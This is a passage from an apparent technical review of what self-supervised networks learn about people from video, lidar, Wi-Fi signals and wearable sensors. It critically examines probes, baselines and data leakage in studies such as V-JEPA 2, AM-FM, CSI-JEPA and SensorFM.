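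The second frame showed only the hand's movement, so the network had to use the hand to predict how the object would move. Aw and colleagues looked inside the network and found several attention heads (parts that fetch information from other places in the picture) that consistently followed the hand while the network predicted the object's movement. This is better evidence that the network uses information about the hand than a successful probe would be.

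The network may still be using something quite simple. The researchers gave it the hand's final position, so it didn't have to predict anything a person does. The test doesn't require the network to treat a hand differently from a stick, which would push a cup in the same way. The network would have to distinguish them if it had to predict the hand's position, because a hand resting on a table, unlike a stick, usually moves on its own.

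### Separating a body from its background

*DINOv3* (2025) presents an image encoder from the matching family, trained without labels or captions. The encoder computes an embedding for the whole picture and one for each small patch. The researchers froze the encoder and tested the patch embeddings. They trained linear probes for tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. For tasks such as finding objects and following them through a video, they compared the embeddings directly, without further training.

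Tests without a trained readout are the best evidence of what the encoder itself separates. If the embeddings of the patches on a woman's face, coat and shoes are more like one another than like the pavement's, an algorithm can cut her out of the picture and find her again in the next frame. Aw and colleagues compared several encoders by matching similar features, and found that DINOv3 was better than their own network's embeddings at outlining objects but worse at estimating motion and depth.

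But an encoder can separate a person from the street without representing that she is a person. It would separate a dog or a postbox in the same way. A linear probe could probably learn the category "person" with few labels, and we should expect this to work even if the encoder had seen few people, given the earlier experiments on filtered photographs.

These encoders do less well on relations between people. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) found that leading image and video networks, some of them self-supervised, differ markedly from people in judging whether two people are facing each other or interacting. The paper's explanation is that people judge this from the position and direction of bodies in three-dimensional space, information that most networks lack in usable form. This fits how these encoders learn, because a matching objective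 that gives a picture and its cropped copy the same embedding hardly rewards tracking which way someone is facing.

### What forecasting asks of a model

Representing how people behave helps a network more when its task is forecasting. How much it must represent depends on how far ahead it has to predict.

A pedestrian walks about 1.4 metres per second. In the 150 to 450 milliseconds between Aw and colleagues' frames, she moves between 20 and 60 centimetres, so a network that extrapolates her current movement will almost always be nearly right. After three seconds she may be more than four metres away, or she may have stopped at the kerb. Predicting which of these will happen requires some information about kerbs, traffic lights and approaching cars, and about how people respond to them.

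What a network learns about people also depends on how developers measure its errors. Suppose a pedestrian reaches the kerb, and people in her situation cross 60% of the time and wait 40% of the time. If a network predicts pixels and training minimizes the squared error, its best prediction is the average of the two futures, with a faint pedestrian on the road and an even fainter one on the kerb. Aw and colleagues mention this blurring as a limitation of their network. If training minimizes the absolute error, the best prediction for each pixel value is the median, which with only two possible futures is the value from the likelier one. The ideal prediction is therefore that she crosses, whether the chance of crossing is 60% or 90%. A network that outputs a probability for each place and is trained with log loss has to get the 60% right. Squared error and log loss therefore require a network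 to estimate how likely she is to cross, while absolute error requires it only to identify the likelier outcome.

The networks trained on children's video have had some success at filling in short gaps. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained a network to reconstruct clips of about four seconds with 90% of the patches hidden. They tested it by removing the middle second of clips from children whose videos it had not seen. The network often filled the gap with plausible movement rather than just copying the nearest frames. But it could use the frames on both sides of the gap, which makes the task much easier than forecasting. The researchers also judged the results by eye.

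They also tested whether this training helped the network learn to recognize actions. After fine-tuning on 10 or 50 labelled clips per action, it did much better than a network that started from random weights. Fine-tuning changes the network, so this result doesn't show whether it had already grouped the clips by action. A two-dimensional map of its embeddings, made before it saw any labels, showed little grouping by action. But reducing embeddings to two dimensions can hide structure, so a linear probe might have found more.

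This study also shows that a network can do well on some tests of action recognition by recognising objects and scenery. On one set of clips, in which people follow instructions such as "pour something into something until it overflows" with many different objects, a version of the network that processed single frames did far worse than the video version. On ordinary YouTube clips of human actions, the gap was much smaller. A network can guess "cutting cake" from a frame showing a cake and a knife, even if it doesn't represent what the person is doing.

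### Anticipating what somebody will do

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a large-scale attempt to learn about behaviour from unlabelled video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They trained it to predict embeddings and used the absolute difference between the predicted and actual embeddings as the error. They argue that predicting embeddings leads the model to represent what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore what isn't, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

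They tested the model on Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of videos from cameras worn by people in their kitchens. The task is to name an action, such as opening the fridge, before it begins. The model scored 39.7 on recall-at-5, which measures how often the correct action is among the top five guesses. This was 44% better than the previous best, which must have been about 27.6.

The names of the actions have to come from labels. Two entries to the 2026 Epic-Kitchens competition, *TAP-JEPA* (2026) and *JFAA* (2026), describe the procedure for the successor model, V-JEPA 2.1:

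1. Developers train the encoder and the predictor on unlabelled video and then freeze both.
2. The encoder processes a clip that ends before the action starts.
3. The predictor computes an estimate of the embeddings of the next moments, without access to the later frames.
4. A classifier receives the embeddings of the clip together with the predicted ones, and outputs a verb, a noun and a combination of the two. This classifier is the only part trained with labels.

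It is therefore the classifier that learns which embeddings usually come before "open fridge". The classifier is also more powerful than a linear probe, because it has several layers and can weigh different parts of the clip against each other. It receives the embeddings of the observed clip as well as the predicted ones, so it could learn to anticipate actions on its own and make little use of the predictor. To find out how much the model itself anticipates, researchers would have to compare this classifier with one that receives only the observed embeddings, and also run both on an untrained network.

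Still, the frozen model must keep a lot of relevant detail for the classifier to succeed, such as which object a hand is approaching and how fast. The camera's position on the cook's head probably helps too. People tend to look at what they are about to pick up, so the movement of the picture gives some information about the next action.

Predicting what someone will do next needn't involve inferring a goal. If somebody holds a knife over an onion, "cut onion" is a good guess for anyone who has seen many kitchens, even without knowing what the person wants to cook. A goal matters when it connects actions that are further apart. For example, two clips might end in the same way, with a woman walking towards a cupboard, but in one she has just switched on the kettle and in the other she has taken out the cereal. If the predictor's embedding of the next moments resembles a cup in the first clip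 and a bowl in the second, it has retained something like her purpose during the walk. Researchers could then swap the relevant part of the embedding between the clips and check whether the cup and bowl swap too.

Even that could be explained by a learned sequence of kettle, cupboard, cup. A test that separates a goal from a habit would need unusual situations, such as a cook whose cups are in the dishwasher. A model that represents her goal should predict that she will turn to the dishwasher, if it has seen where the cups are. The two-frame network of Aw and colleagues can't pass such a test, because it gets no information from before the first frame. V-JEPA 2 processes longer clips, so it could in principle, but its score on Epic-Kitchens doesn't show that it would.

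### Forecasting laser scans

Cars with laser scanners produce another large supply of unlabelled data. A scanner sends out pulses of light in many directions and measures how long each one takes to come back. Each returning pulse shows that something solid was at that distance and that the space in front of it was empty. A network can therefore estimate from earlier scans how likely each point in space is to be occupied a second or two later, and a later scan can show where it was wrong. *UnO* (2024) is a model that learns this way to perceive and forecast occupied space without supervision.

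Measuring what such a model has learned about people requires separate scores for pedestrians and cyclists, because they barely affect an overall score. Suppose a scanner sends pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 20 metres, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall covers about 1.4 by 4.9 degrees, so roughly 85 pulses hit her. If the whole scan has 100,000 returns, fewer than 0.1% come from her, and at 40 metres the share is only a quarter as large. A model could misplace every pedestrian and still get an excellent average score by predicting roads, walls and parked cars well.

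The training objective has the same bias as the overall score, so learning to represent pedestrians gains the network little, and a network with limited capacity may learn them late or badly. Still, Ondrúška and colleagues' network for the road junction learned features that, with a few labels, separated pedestrians from cyclists and cars. But their scanner was stationary, so anything that moved stood out. When the scanner is on a moving car, nearly everything in the scan shifts, and the network has to account for the car's own movement first.

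Even a perfect forecast of occupied space would predict only paths. A pedestrian waiting for a friend and one waiting for a gap in the traffic take up space in the same way while they wait. Laser scans show which way a person's body is facing and, at short range, perhaps the head, which gives some indication of what the person will do. Training would favour keeping this information if it improved the network's forecasts enough.

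### Looking inside models that drive

Driving models seem more likely than most to represent other people, because a driving model's output should depend on the people around it. Researchers have begun to examine the internal representations of driving models, but most of the models they have examined were trained on more than sensor data.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes to find out what a driving network predicts about the vehicles around it, and relates errors in these predictions to the network's own plan. A probe for what another car will do is indirectly a probe for what its driver will do. If the network's plan goes wrong exactly when its internal prediction about another car is wrong, the network probably uses that prediction, although a hard scene could also cause both errors.

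In *What Do They See?*, Panda (2026) intervened more directly by painting individual objects out of 210 driving scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset, and measuring how much this changed the path planned by a driving model called Alpamayo 1. Removing pedestrians and vehicles in the car's path had the largest effect. Removing traffic lights had a large effect for the few pixels they cover, and in some scenes the model reacted strongly to objects that a human driver would consider irrelevant.

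So this model uses the presence of pedestrians, which none of the probes on image encoders could show. But Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, so it learned from text and recorded driving as well as images. Human drivers brake for pedestrians, and learning to reproduce their paths gives the model a strong hint about which objects matter. We can't infer that a model trained only to predict what its camera will record next would give pedestrians the same weight. Erasing a pedestrian also doesn't show how the model represented her. Replacing her with a bollard of the same size would test whether the model distinguishes people from obstacles, and turning her to face away from the road would test whether it takes account of what she is likely to do.

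Such interventions are harder to make inside world models that forecast a compressed version of the scene. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that the directions researchers find in these models often don't correspond to anything that could be changed in the street, such as the position of another road user, and that they can differ from one training run to the next. We should expect this from Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because the data alone don't determine how a network divides up a scene. A probe trained on labelled data could still recover a road user's position. But if a researcher changes one number in the embedding and the car brakes, the change may have moved a pedestrian in the represented scene, made the road wetter, or both.

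### Who points the camera

The people who film and edit internet video shape it heavily, even when they don't label it. They start recording when something happens, keep the person in the middle of the frame and cut out the uneventful minutes. A network trained on this video therefore gets clips that begin and end where the actions do.

Developers then select again. According to the sampling weights Assran and colleagues give, about 56% of V-JEPA 2's training samples came from three collections: clips of people following instructions, clips of human actions and YouTube tutorials. Another 19% came from a huge general collection of YouTube videos, from which they kept the scenes that resembled four target datasets. One of the four was the training part of Epic-Kitchens, whose test part they later used to measure anticipation. They made sure that none of the test videos were in the pool. But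 because they had searched for scenes like those in the test, the results don't show what a model would learn from arbitrary video. Selecting scenes this way raised a smaller model's average score on six recognition tasks by 1.4 points.

The child-camera studies are the best available check on how much such choices matter, because nobody framed or edited those recordings. When each source supplied about 200 hours of video, Orhan and Lake's encoder trained on child S performed nearly as well as the one trained on YouTube action clips, and the video networks of Orhan, Wang and colleagues learned actions about equally well from either source. Aw and colleagues also lost little by training on children's video instead of a similar amount of YouTube clips. For these methods, professional or amateur camera work seems to add only a little.

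The choice of video may matter more for other training methods. Aw and colleagues also used the V-JEPA 2 method to train a model on the children's recordings, and it did clearly worse on the tests with hands than the original V-JEPA 2, which made almost no errors. The original was trained on video that was both better chosen and far more plentiful, so we can't tell whether the choice or the amount of video explains the gap.

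Orhan and Lake point out that children also partly shape what their cameras record, by moving around and turning towards what interests them. The most frequent labels for S suggest that this was often the child's mother. A scanner on a car is less selective, since it covers its surroundings whether or not anything is going on. But its driver keeps to streets where other people are and slows down when they step into the road, so even the scanner's movement contains information about pedestrians. A sensor fixed to a wall doesn't move, so it lacks this source of information and may record an empty room for much of the day.

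## Wi-Fi signals and home sensors

A Wi-Fi router stays in one place and measures the radio channel whether or not anything is happening, so its recordings lack the framing and editing that shape internet video. Nobody could recognize a person in them by eye. What a network can learn about the residents from them depends first on how a body changes a radio signal.

### How a body changes the signal

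Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, model the channel as the sum of the paths along which radio waves reach the receiver. For one pair of antennas, their model reduces to

H(f) = Σₗ αₗ e^(−i2πfτₗ)

where f is the frequency, αₗ the strength of path l and τₗ its travel time. AM-FM and CSI-JEPA, the two Wi-Fi encoders from the first section, use only the size of H(f), because ordinary Wi-Fi hardware measures its phase unreliably.

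Suppose there are only two paths, a fixed one with strength a and one with strength b that bounces off a resident. Then

|H(f)|² = a² + b² + 2ab cos(2πd/λ)

where d is the extra length of the second path and λ the wavelength, about 5.8 centimetres at 5.18 GHz. Whenever the resident's movement changes d by 5.8 centimetres, the signal goes through one full cycle of stronger and weaker.

Breathing moves the chest by perhaps half a centimetre, which changes the path length by up to a centimetre, or a sixth of a cycle. The signal therefore rises and falls slightly with each breath, 0.2 to 0.5 times per second. The size of this change depends on d. A sixth of a cycle hardly changes the cosine near its peak, but has about seven times the effect on the steepest part of the curve. Measuring many frequencies helps because a breath missed at one frequency may be detectable at another. For example, if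 the second path is three metres longer than the first, two frequencies 40 MHz apart differ by 0.4 of a cycle.

Walking has a much larger effect. Someone who walks towards the devices at 1.4 metres per second shortens the path by up to 2.8 metres per second, so the signal fluctuates up to 48 times per second. The legs and torso speed up and slow down with each step, so the pattern of these fluctuations repeats at the gait rate of 1 to 2 cycles per second. A robot vacuum cleaner also causes fluctuations, but it doesn't take steps or breathe. The rhythms of walking and breathing are the main thing that could let a network separate people from other moving objects.

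### What AM-FM's training rewarded

Zhu and colleagues trained AM-FM, which has five million weights, on 9.2 million unlabelled windows from the eleven homes. Each window contains 500 readings per frequency, or five seconds at the target rate of 100 readings per second. The windows add up to roughly 530 days, so the 439 days that the team reports are probably a total over all devices. With six to nine devices recording at once, each home would have been recorded for about a week on average.

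The network processed each five-second window separately. A window contains one to three breaths and several steps, so the network could learn about breathing and walking, but it had no way to learn that somebody gets up at seven.

Each of its three objectives brought in some knowledge about people. For the matching objective, the team chose mild alterations that preserve the activity in a recording, such as shifts of at most two readings and changes in strength of about 2%. The network also had to give different windows dissimilar embeddings. Most pairs of windows in a batch come from different rooms or devices, so the network can distinguish them by the walls and the hardware. It needs information about the residents mainly to distinguish windows from the same device in the same room.

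Under the reconstruction objective, the network received about 81% of the readings and had to output the whole signal, so most of its error was measured on readings it had received. It couldn't just copy them, because the encoder compressed the frequencies at each moment into ten channels. This rewarded the encoder for keeping whatever explained most of the variation, which would include a moving body if its effect was strong enough.

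The third objective was to predict the autocorrelation of the signal's energy. If sₜ is the average energy at moment t, the target is

ACF[k] = Σₜ sₜ sₜ₊ₖ / Σₜ sₜ²

for the first 50 values of the delay k. In an empty room, much of the variation is noise that changes from one reading to the next. A moving body makes the energy rise and fall more smoothly, so nearby readings resemble each other.

This objective probably taught the network less about human rhythms than its description suggests. Fifty readings cover half a second, which is long enough for one cycle of the fastest gait but not for a breath, which takes two to five seconds. The published formula also doesn't subtract the average energy. If the energy varies by 10% around its average, the target for pure noise differs by only about 1% from the target for a slow, smooth movement. The team may have subtracted the average in practice,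 but it reports no version trained without this objective, so we can't tell how much the objective contributed.

### Impressive scores against a weak baseline

Zhu and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a classifier on its output, and compared the result with the same kind of network trained from random weights on the labels alone. The frozen encoder reached an AUROC of 0.989 for occupancy, compared with 0.566 for the network trained from scratch. The scores were 0.992 and 0.593 for telling human motion from that of pets, robots and fans, and 0.915 and 0.527 for activity. They were nearly the same for identity (0.996 and 0.995), and the frozen encoder did worse on falls (0.873 against 0.916).

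The large gaps may overstate how much training without labels taught the network about people. The network trained from scratch had all the labels but apparently learned nothing from them on two tasks, recognizing activity and estimating a person's distance from the device. For activity, it had an accuracy of 52.0% and an average F-score of 0.137 over five categories. A classifier that gives the most common answer for every recording would get the same scores, because its F-score would be 2 × 0.52 / 1.52 = 0.684 for that category and zero for the other four, which averages 0.137. The distance scores also match those of a constant answer.

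Other networks learn these tasks from labels without difficulty. Largely the same team introduced most of the test recordings in *CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They also trained several standard networks from scratch in that paper, including a transformer, the same general type as AM-FM.

| Accuracy | AM-FM's network from scratch | Frozen AM-FM encoder | CSI-Bench transformer from scratch |
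|---|---|---|---|
| Human, pet, robot or fan | 52.2% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Room | 27.3% | 91.4% | 99.3% |
| Activity | 52.0% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Distance from the device | 28.4% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| Identity | 94.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Fall | 82.7% | 80.1% | 94.3% |

The comparison is not exact. For example, the two papers give different sample counts for the distance task, and AM-FM's input format fits 112 combinations of frequency and antenna pair, while the devices in the motion-source test produce 232. Still, a transformer without pretraining matched or beat the frozen encoder on nearly every task, so AM-FM's large gains over its own baseline mostly show that the baseline failed to train.

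A second problem is that the classifier on top of the frozen encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the embeddings of successive moments and can detect rhythms by itself. Zhu and colleagues sensibly chose it because averaging over time would discard the signal's dynamics, but it makes the test much weaker evidence about the encoder than a linear probe would be. In CSI-Bench, a larger LSTM identified the source of motion from the raw readings with 98.4% accuracy.

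The team's tests with fewer labels suggest that much of the ability to identify the source of motion came from training the classifier. With 500 labelled examples per category, the frozen encoder reached an AUROC of 0.661 on this task, compared with 0.992 with the full training set, which in CSI-Bench has more than 40,000 examples. If the encoder had cleanly separated people from pets and fans, a simple classifier should have needed far fewer examples. When the team also trained small additional layers inside the encoder, 500 examples per category were enough to reach 0.921, so pretraining had produced a useful starting point even though the distinction was hard to read out directly.

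Testing an untrained encoder with the same LSTM would have shown how much the training added. Zhu and colleagues report no such test, but they compared the embeddings of trained and untrained encoders. The average distance between category centres was 26 times greater after training. However, they didn't divide this distance by the spread within each category. Multiplying every embedding by 26 would increase the distance just as much without making the categories easier to tell apart. Two-dimensional maps of the embeddings show clearer groups for falls and rooms after training, which is better evidence, though only visual.

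There is no CSI-Bench score for occupancy to compare with. The test used about 150 minutes of recordings with people present and 150 minutes from empty homes, taken from six households, or about 25 minutes of each per home if spread evenly. Any other difference between the occupied and empty recordings, such as a television being on or the hour of the day, could have helped the classifier. The score of 0.989 shows that the encoder's output distinguishes these occupied and empty periods very well, but it is much weaker evidence that the encoder would detect a person in an unfamiliar home.

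### Recognizing residents by their rooms

The identity scores may depend more on rooms than on people. The identity recordings in CSI-Bench come from six people and six homes. Zhu and colleagues tested activity and distance recognition in a home held out from training, but not identity recognition, probably because each participant was recorded in only one home and holding it out would also have removed the person. If so, a classifier could identify all six people from the walls and furniture in their homes. Even switching to unfamiliar devices lowered the transformer's identity accuracy from 99.5% to 59.9%, which is hard to explain if it had mainly learned how each person walks.

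Two further results from AM-FM fit this explanation. In one, the team added alterations common in training on photographs, such as cropping and distortion, to those designed for Wi-Fi. In the other, it trained a larger network with 12 million weights. The table gives the AUROC for each, with small trainable layers added to the pretrained encoder.

| | AM-FM | With image-style alterations | 12 million weights |
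|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.923 | 0.561 | 0.524 |
| Distance from the device | 0.936 | 0.608 | 0.496 |
| Occupancy | 0.989 | 0.882 | 0.651 |
| Fall | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.627 |
| Room | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Identity | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

In both cases, activity recognition dropped almost to chance, while room and identity recognition hardly changed. The AM-FM paper itself groups identity with location as a "spatial-signature" task. If the encoder had identified people by their gait, losing the ability to recognize walking and running should have made it worse at identifying them too.

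The experiment with image-style alterations is the best evidence from Wi-Fi that the training objective affects what a network learns about people, because only the alterations changed while the recordings and architecture stayed the same. A cat is still recognizable after a photograph is cropped and stretched, but the same alterations can remove a person's steps from a radio recording or change their rhythm. A network trained to give the original and altered recordings the same embedding learns to ignore these differences in steps and rhythm. The walls affect both recordings in much the same way, so the embedding still contains information about the room.

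The size of the drop doesn't prove that the encoder had discarded the information, though. The same architecture had failed to learn activity from labels when it started from random weights, so 0.561 may partly reflect another failure of the labelled training.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger network's failure to a lack of data for its size, though a problem with the training run seems at least as likely. A lack of data would explain a small drop in performance, but a network with somewhat too many weights rarely falls to chance on half its tasks, and the training set contained hundreds of billions of readings. The larger network may have satisfied the matching objective by using differences between rooms and devices, and learned little else.

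The encoder's training data may also have included some of the test homes. Five homes in the CSI-Bench list match homes in the AM-FM list in type, floor area and layout, including a 714-square-foot one-bedroom apartment and a 1,904-square-foot two-story house. Two of the five are among the six homes used in the activity and identity tests. Neither paper mentions an overlap, and two apartments can have the same size by coincidence, but five chance matches among eleven homes seem unlikely for one team. Some residents probably took part in both collections too. The encoder wouldn't have received any labels from this overlap, but it would have trained on signals from the test rooms.

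Even without this overlap, the standard CSI-Bench tests are easy. They divide individual windows into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A session of walking or of a running vacuum cleaner lasts several minutes and yields dozens of windows, so windows from the same session can appear in both the training and test data. CSI-Bench also reports results for its transformer in a home that was new to it. Accuracy on activity fell from 75.4% to 54.9%. Walking seems to make up about half of these recordings, so always answering "walking" would have scored almost as well. Accuracy on distance fell from 77.5% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. AM-FM claims robustness across environments but reports no test in a new home.

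### Hiding the parts that change

CSI-JEPA is a cleaner test in some respects. Luo and colleagues trained it on unlabelled windows from CSI-Bench, then read out its averaged embeddings with a linear probe and a small two-layer network. Unlike an LSTM, neither can track a rhythm from one moment to the next, so any rhythm they detect must already be in the embedding.

With the small network as the readout, the frozen encoder beat a transformer trained from scratch by 10.6 percentage points on telling human from non-human motion, averaged over training sets of 10 to 10,000 labels. The advantage was 9.2 points for breathing and 7.4 for falls. For breathing, the encoder with 500 labels came within five points of the transformer's accuracy with 10,000.

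CSI-JEPA did not help identify which room a person was in. Its average accuracy was 1.8 points lower than the transformer's, and it did not reduce the number of labels needed. Luo and colleagues suggest that movements look alike in different homes, whereas a location's signature depends on the walls around it. AM-FM did very well at identifying rooms, and the difference in training objectives could explain this. AM-FM's matching objective rewards telling apart windows of data from different places, while CSI-JEPA predicts hidden parts of a recording from the rest of it, and the room stays the same throughout each recording.

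Changing which part of the recording was hidden made a moderate difference. Luo and colleagues hid a rectangle covering 15% to 30% of the recording. They chose its position partly at random and partly by their score for how strongly the signal changed there. The table compares this with hiding a random rectangle, all frequencies for a stretch of time, or one frequency band for the whole recording.

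| What the training hid | Activity | Distance | Fall | Breathing | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with strong changes | 79.7% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| A random rectangle | 76.4% | 81.6% | 91.3% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| A stretch of time | 77.3% | 84.3% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| A frequency band | 64.1% | 72.5% | 84.0% | 96.4% | 99.5% |

Hiding a frequency band was clearly worst for activity. The network could fill the gap from the other frequencies at each moment, without learning how a movement continues. Favouring regions with strong changes improved activity by about three points and distance by about five over random rectangles, but it didn't improve breathing, which makes sense because breathing changes the signal slowly. At 30 readings per second, a breathing rhythm of 0.3 cycles per second changes by at most about 6% of its strength between two readings, and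 noise may easily change more. The score therefore favours fast movement, and probably noise, over a person lying still.

Luo and colleagues also compared embedding prediction with reconstruction, using the same recordings and an encoder of the same size. With linear probes, embedding prediction did better on most tasks, including breathing and identity, while reconstruction was slightly better at separating human from non-human motion. The two versions differed in how much of the recording they hid and in how they summarized it for the probe, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

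These tests use CSI-Bench's split, so the encoder had trained on other windows from the same homes, people and probably sessions. To test whether the encoder would work elsewhere, Luo and colleagues applied it without further training to MMFi, a dataset with different Wi-Fi hardware, rooms and people. They trained new probes on data from some MMFi participants and tested them on data from others.

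A linear probe trained with 1,000 labels separated vigorous from gentle movements with 70.6% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a probe on averaged raw readings. Balanced accuracy, which can't be inflated by always giving the same answer, was 65.4%, compared with 49.1% on the raw readings. With only 240 labels, the small network distinguished bowing from jumping with 79.6% accuracy, compared with 56.7% on the raw readings.

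This is the most convincing evidence in either study that an encoder trained on unlabelled Wi-Fi recordings makes human movement decodable for new people in new rooms. It is weaker evidence that the encoder learned this in training. A linear probe on raw readings can barely measure how vigorous a movement is, because the same fluctuation raises a given reading in one window and lowers it in the next. A simple calculation of how much the signal varies would turn these fluctuations into something a probe can use, and an untrained encoder might too. Luo and colleagues did not compare CSI-JEPA with either on MMFi.

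Neither Wi-Fi team tested whether its network uses information about people to make its own predictions. AM-FM would suit such a test better because it outputs readings, so researchers could edit an embedding and check whether the readings change.

### Feedback that a nearby laptop can record

Researchers need special access to a device to record CSI, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices allow it. Beamforming feedback is far easier to get because devices send it without encryption, so a nearby laptop can record it. A modern router with several antennas can use this feedback to direct its signal towards a particular device. The router sends a known test signal, and the device measures how the signal arrived and returns a compressed summary. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which eavesdroppers used this feedback to detect through a wall whether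 a room was occupied and to infer keystrokes.

The summary contains less than full CSI, but it preserves how the signal's phase differs between the router's antennas and between frequencies. Zhang and colleagues use these differences to estimate the direction in which each path leaves the router and how much longer it takes than the direct path. The result is a heatmap of directions and delays. Their system, BeamLens, uses one router with a horizontal row of antennas and another with a vertical row, so that one heatmap covers the width of a body and the other its height.

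Before each session, the system records the empty room for a few seconds and later subtracts this background from every heatmap. What remains is mostly the person. A network then trains on the heatmaps with two objectives:

- It gives the horizontal and vertical heatmaps from the same moment similar embeddings, and treats heatmaps from just before and after as partial matches.
- It reconstructs a hidden stretch of the sequence from the frames around it. The stretch is continuous because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the network could otherwise copy them.

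Zhang and colleagues froze the trained network and used labels to train additional networks. These recognized activities with 90.2% accuracy and located the body's joints with an average error of 8.6 centimetres. Their estimates of the person's silhouette had an overlap score of 70.6% (the area shared by the estimated and true silhouettes, divided by the total area the two cover together). The researchers report that the system generalizes well to new rooms and people.

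We learn far more about a body from its position to within nine centimetres than from occupancy or activity. But much of this detail comes from how the researchers process the signal before any learning starts. The heatmaps already show roughly where a body is, so the network's contribution depends on how much worse the same additional networks would do on the heatmaps alone.

BeamLens also depends on human knowledge more than AM-FM and CSI-JEPA do. Somebody has to make sure the room is empty during the background recording, which amounts to one label per session. After the subtraction, the person is nearly all that the horizontal and vertical heatmaps have in common, so the network can hardly meet the matching objective without representing that person. The network still gets no labels for postures or activities, but its designers have already decided what it should treat as background.

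### Sensors with two states

Many homes have much simpler sensors, such as motion detectors, contacts on doors and pressure mats under beds. Each has two states, and together they may produce only a few hundred events a day. A single event carries almost no information about a body, so a network would have to learn about the residents from the order and timing of events.

Learning to predict the next sensor event could, in principle, lead a network to represent individual people. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally likely to leave the bedroom first. Anna goes to the bathroom next 90% of the time and Ben 20% of the time, and otherwise they go to the kitchen. A network that can't tell them apart gives the bathroom a 55% chance, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the next event. Knowing who got up would reduce this to 0.60 bits on average. If earlier events help indicate who it was, for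 example because Ben's side of the bed has its own pressure mat, the network can predict better by keeping track of that, even if no event contains a name. This wouldn't work if Anna and Ben had identical habits, or if they got up together and their events mixed.

Sensor names can also bring in human knowledge. Installers often call a sensor "fridge door" or "bedroom motion", and a developer might pass these words to the network through a language model. The network could then relate the fridge to food before processing any events, but it would no longer be learning from sensor data alone. A network that receives only "sensor 7" has to work out from the events that this sensor tends to fire in the morning, shortly after the one in the hallway and before the kettle switches on.

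## Wearables, and sensors that record only the effects of human activity

Motion detectors and door contacts record whoever is at home. A smartwatch stays on one wrist for most of the day and night, so nearly everything it records concerns one person. People also affect the readings of seismometers and satellite cameras, but nobody could pick out an individual in those readings.

### From a minute of pulse to a whole day

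The first large wearable models used short recordings. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) describes encoders that Apple trained on data from its watches. A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting how much comes back, which changes as blood flows past. The researchers could predict people's age from the embeddings of these pulse recordings with an average error of about three years, and their sex with a score of 0.989 out of 1. Embeddings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, gave an average error of about six years for age and a score of 0.951 for sex.

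The researchers used a matching objective. In one version, they paired recordings from the same participant, even if the person was resting during one and had just climbed the stairs before the other. This rewards the encoder for keeping whatever stays constant in a person, including age and sex. The encoder receives no information about anyone's age, but training requires knowing which recordings come from the same person.

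The three-year error doesn't carry over to every group. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026) tested freely available pulse encoders on 906 surgical patients, keeping the encoders frozen and adding a linear probe. The average error was eight to ten years. For comparison, always guessing the average age would miss by an average of 15 years in a group with ages spread evenly from 20 to 80. The paper attributes the larger error to the small number of labelled patients, the use of a finger sensor instead of a watch, and the drugs patients received during surgery, which change the shape of the pulse.

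A model can learn little about how somebody lives from a minute of their pulse. In *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Large Sensor Model on up to 40 million hours of data from about 165,000 people. The model processed five hours at a time and learned to fill in recordings with 80% of the data hidden. The team tested it on detecting exercise and on telling apart activities such as swimming and running. Five hours is long enough to include a swim, but too short to include both the time someone gets up and the time they go to bed. In *A Foundation Model for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used full weeks of data from 21,538 Americans, but the data included only how much each person moved in each minute. The researchers predicted depression and the use of psychiatric medication, but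 they fine-tuned the encoder with labels, so their results don't show what it had learned before fine-tuning.

### What SensorFM receives and predicts

SensorFM, the wearable model from the first section, combines many signals with a full day of context. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 175 million day-long recordings from five million Fitbit and Pixel watch users in more than 100 countries. That is about 250 billion minutes, so the advertised trillion minutes probably comes from counting the watch's five sensors separately.

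SensorFM receives 34 numbers per minute, such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature, which software has calculated from the raw sensor readings. The watches discard the raw readings to save battery and storage. Some of the numbers come from other trained models. A neural network estimates blood oxygen, and another algorithm classifies sleep as light, deep or REM (the stage with the most dreams). Training such algorithms usually requires labelled examples, so human judgements about sleep probably entered SensorFM's training even though nobody labelled its recordings. The model also receives the time of day, the day of the week and the day of the year.

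For training, the team divided each of the 34 signals into 20-minute pieces. It then hid either a random 80% of the pieces, a continuous block covering half the day, or half of the signals. The model learned to reconstruct the hidden part, and the team counted errors only on readings that the watch had recorded.

People differ in their resting heart rate, in how much their heart rate varies and in when they sleep. A model that works out these traits from the visible part of the day can fill in the hidden part more accurately. It doesn't need to represent age to do this, but age affects all of these traits, so a probe can probably read age from them. It also helped that the team scaled each signal using its average and spread across all participants. Scaling each person's signals separately would have removed many of the differences between people, and with them much of the benefit of representing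 who is wearing the watch.

### What a linear probe finds

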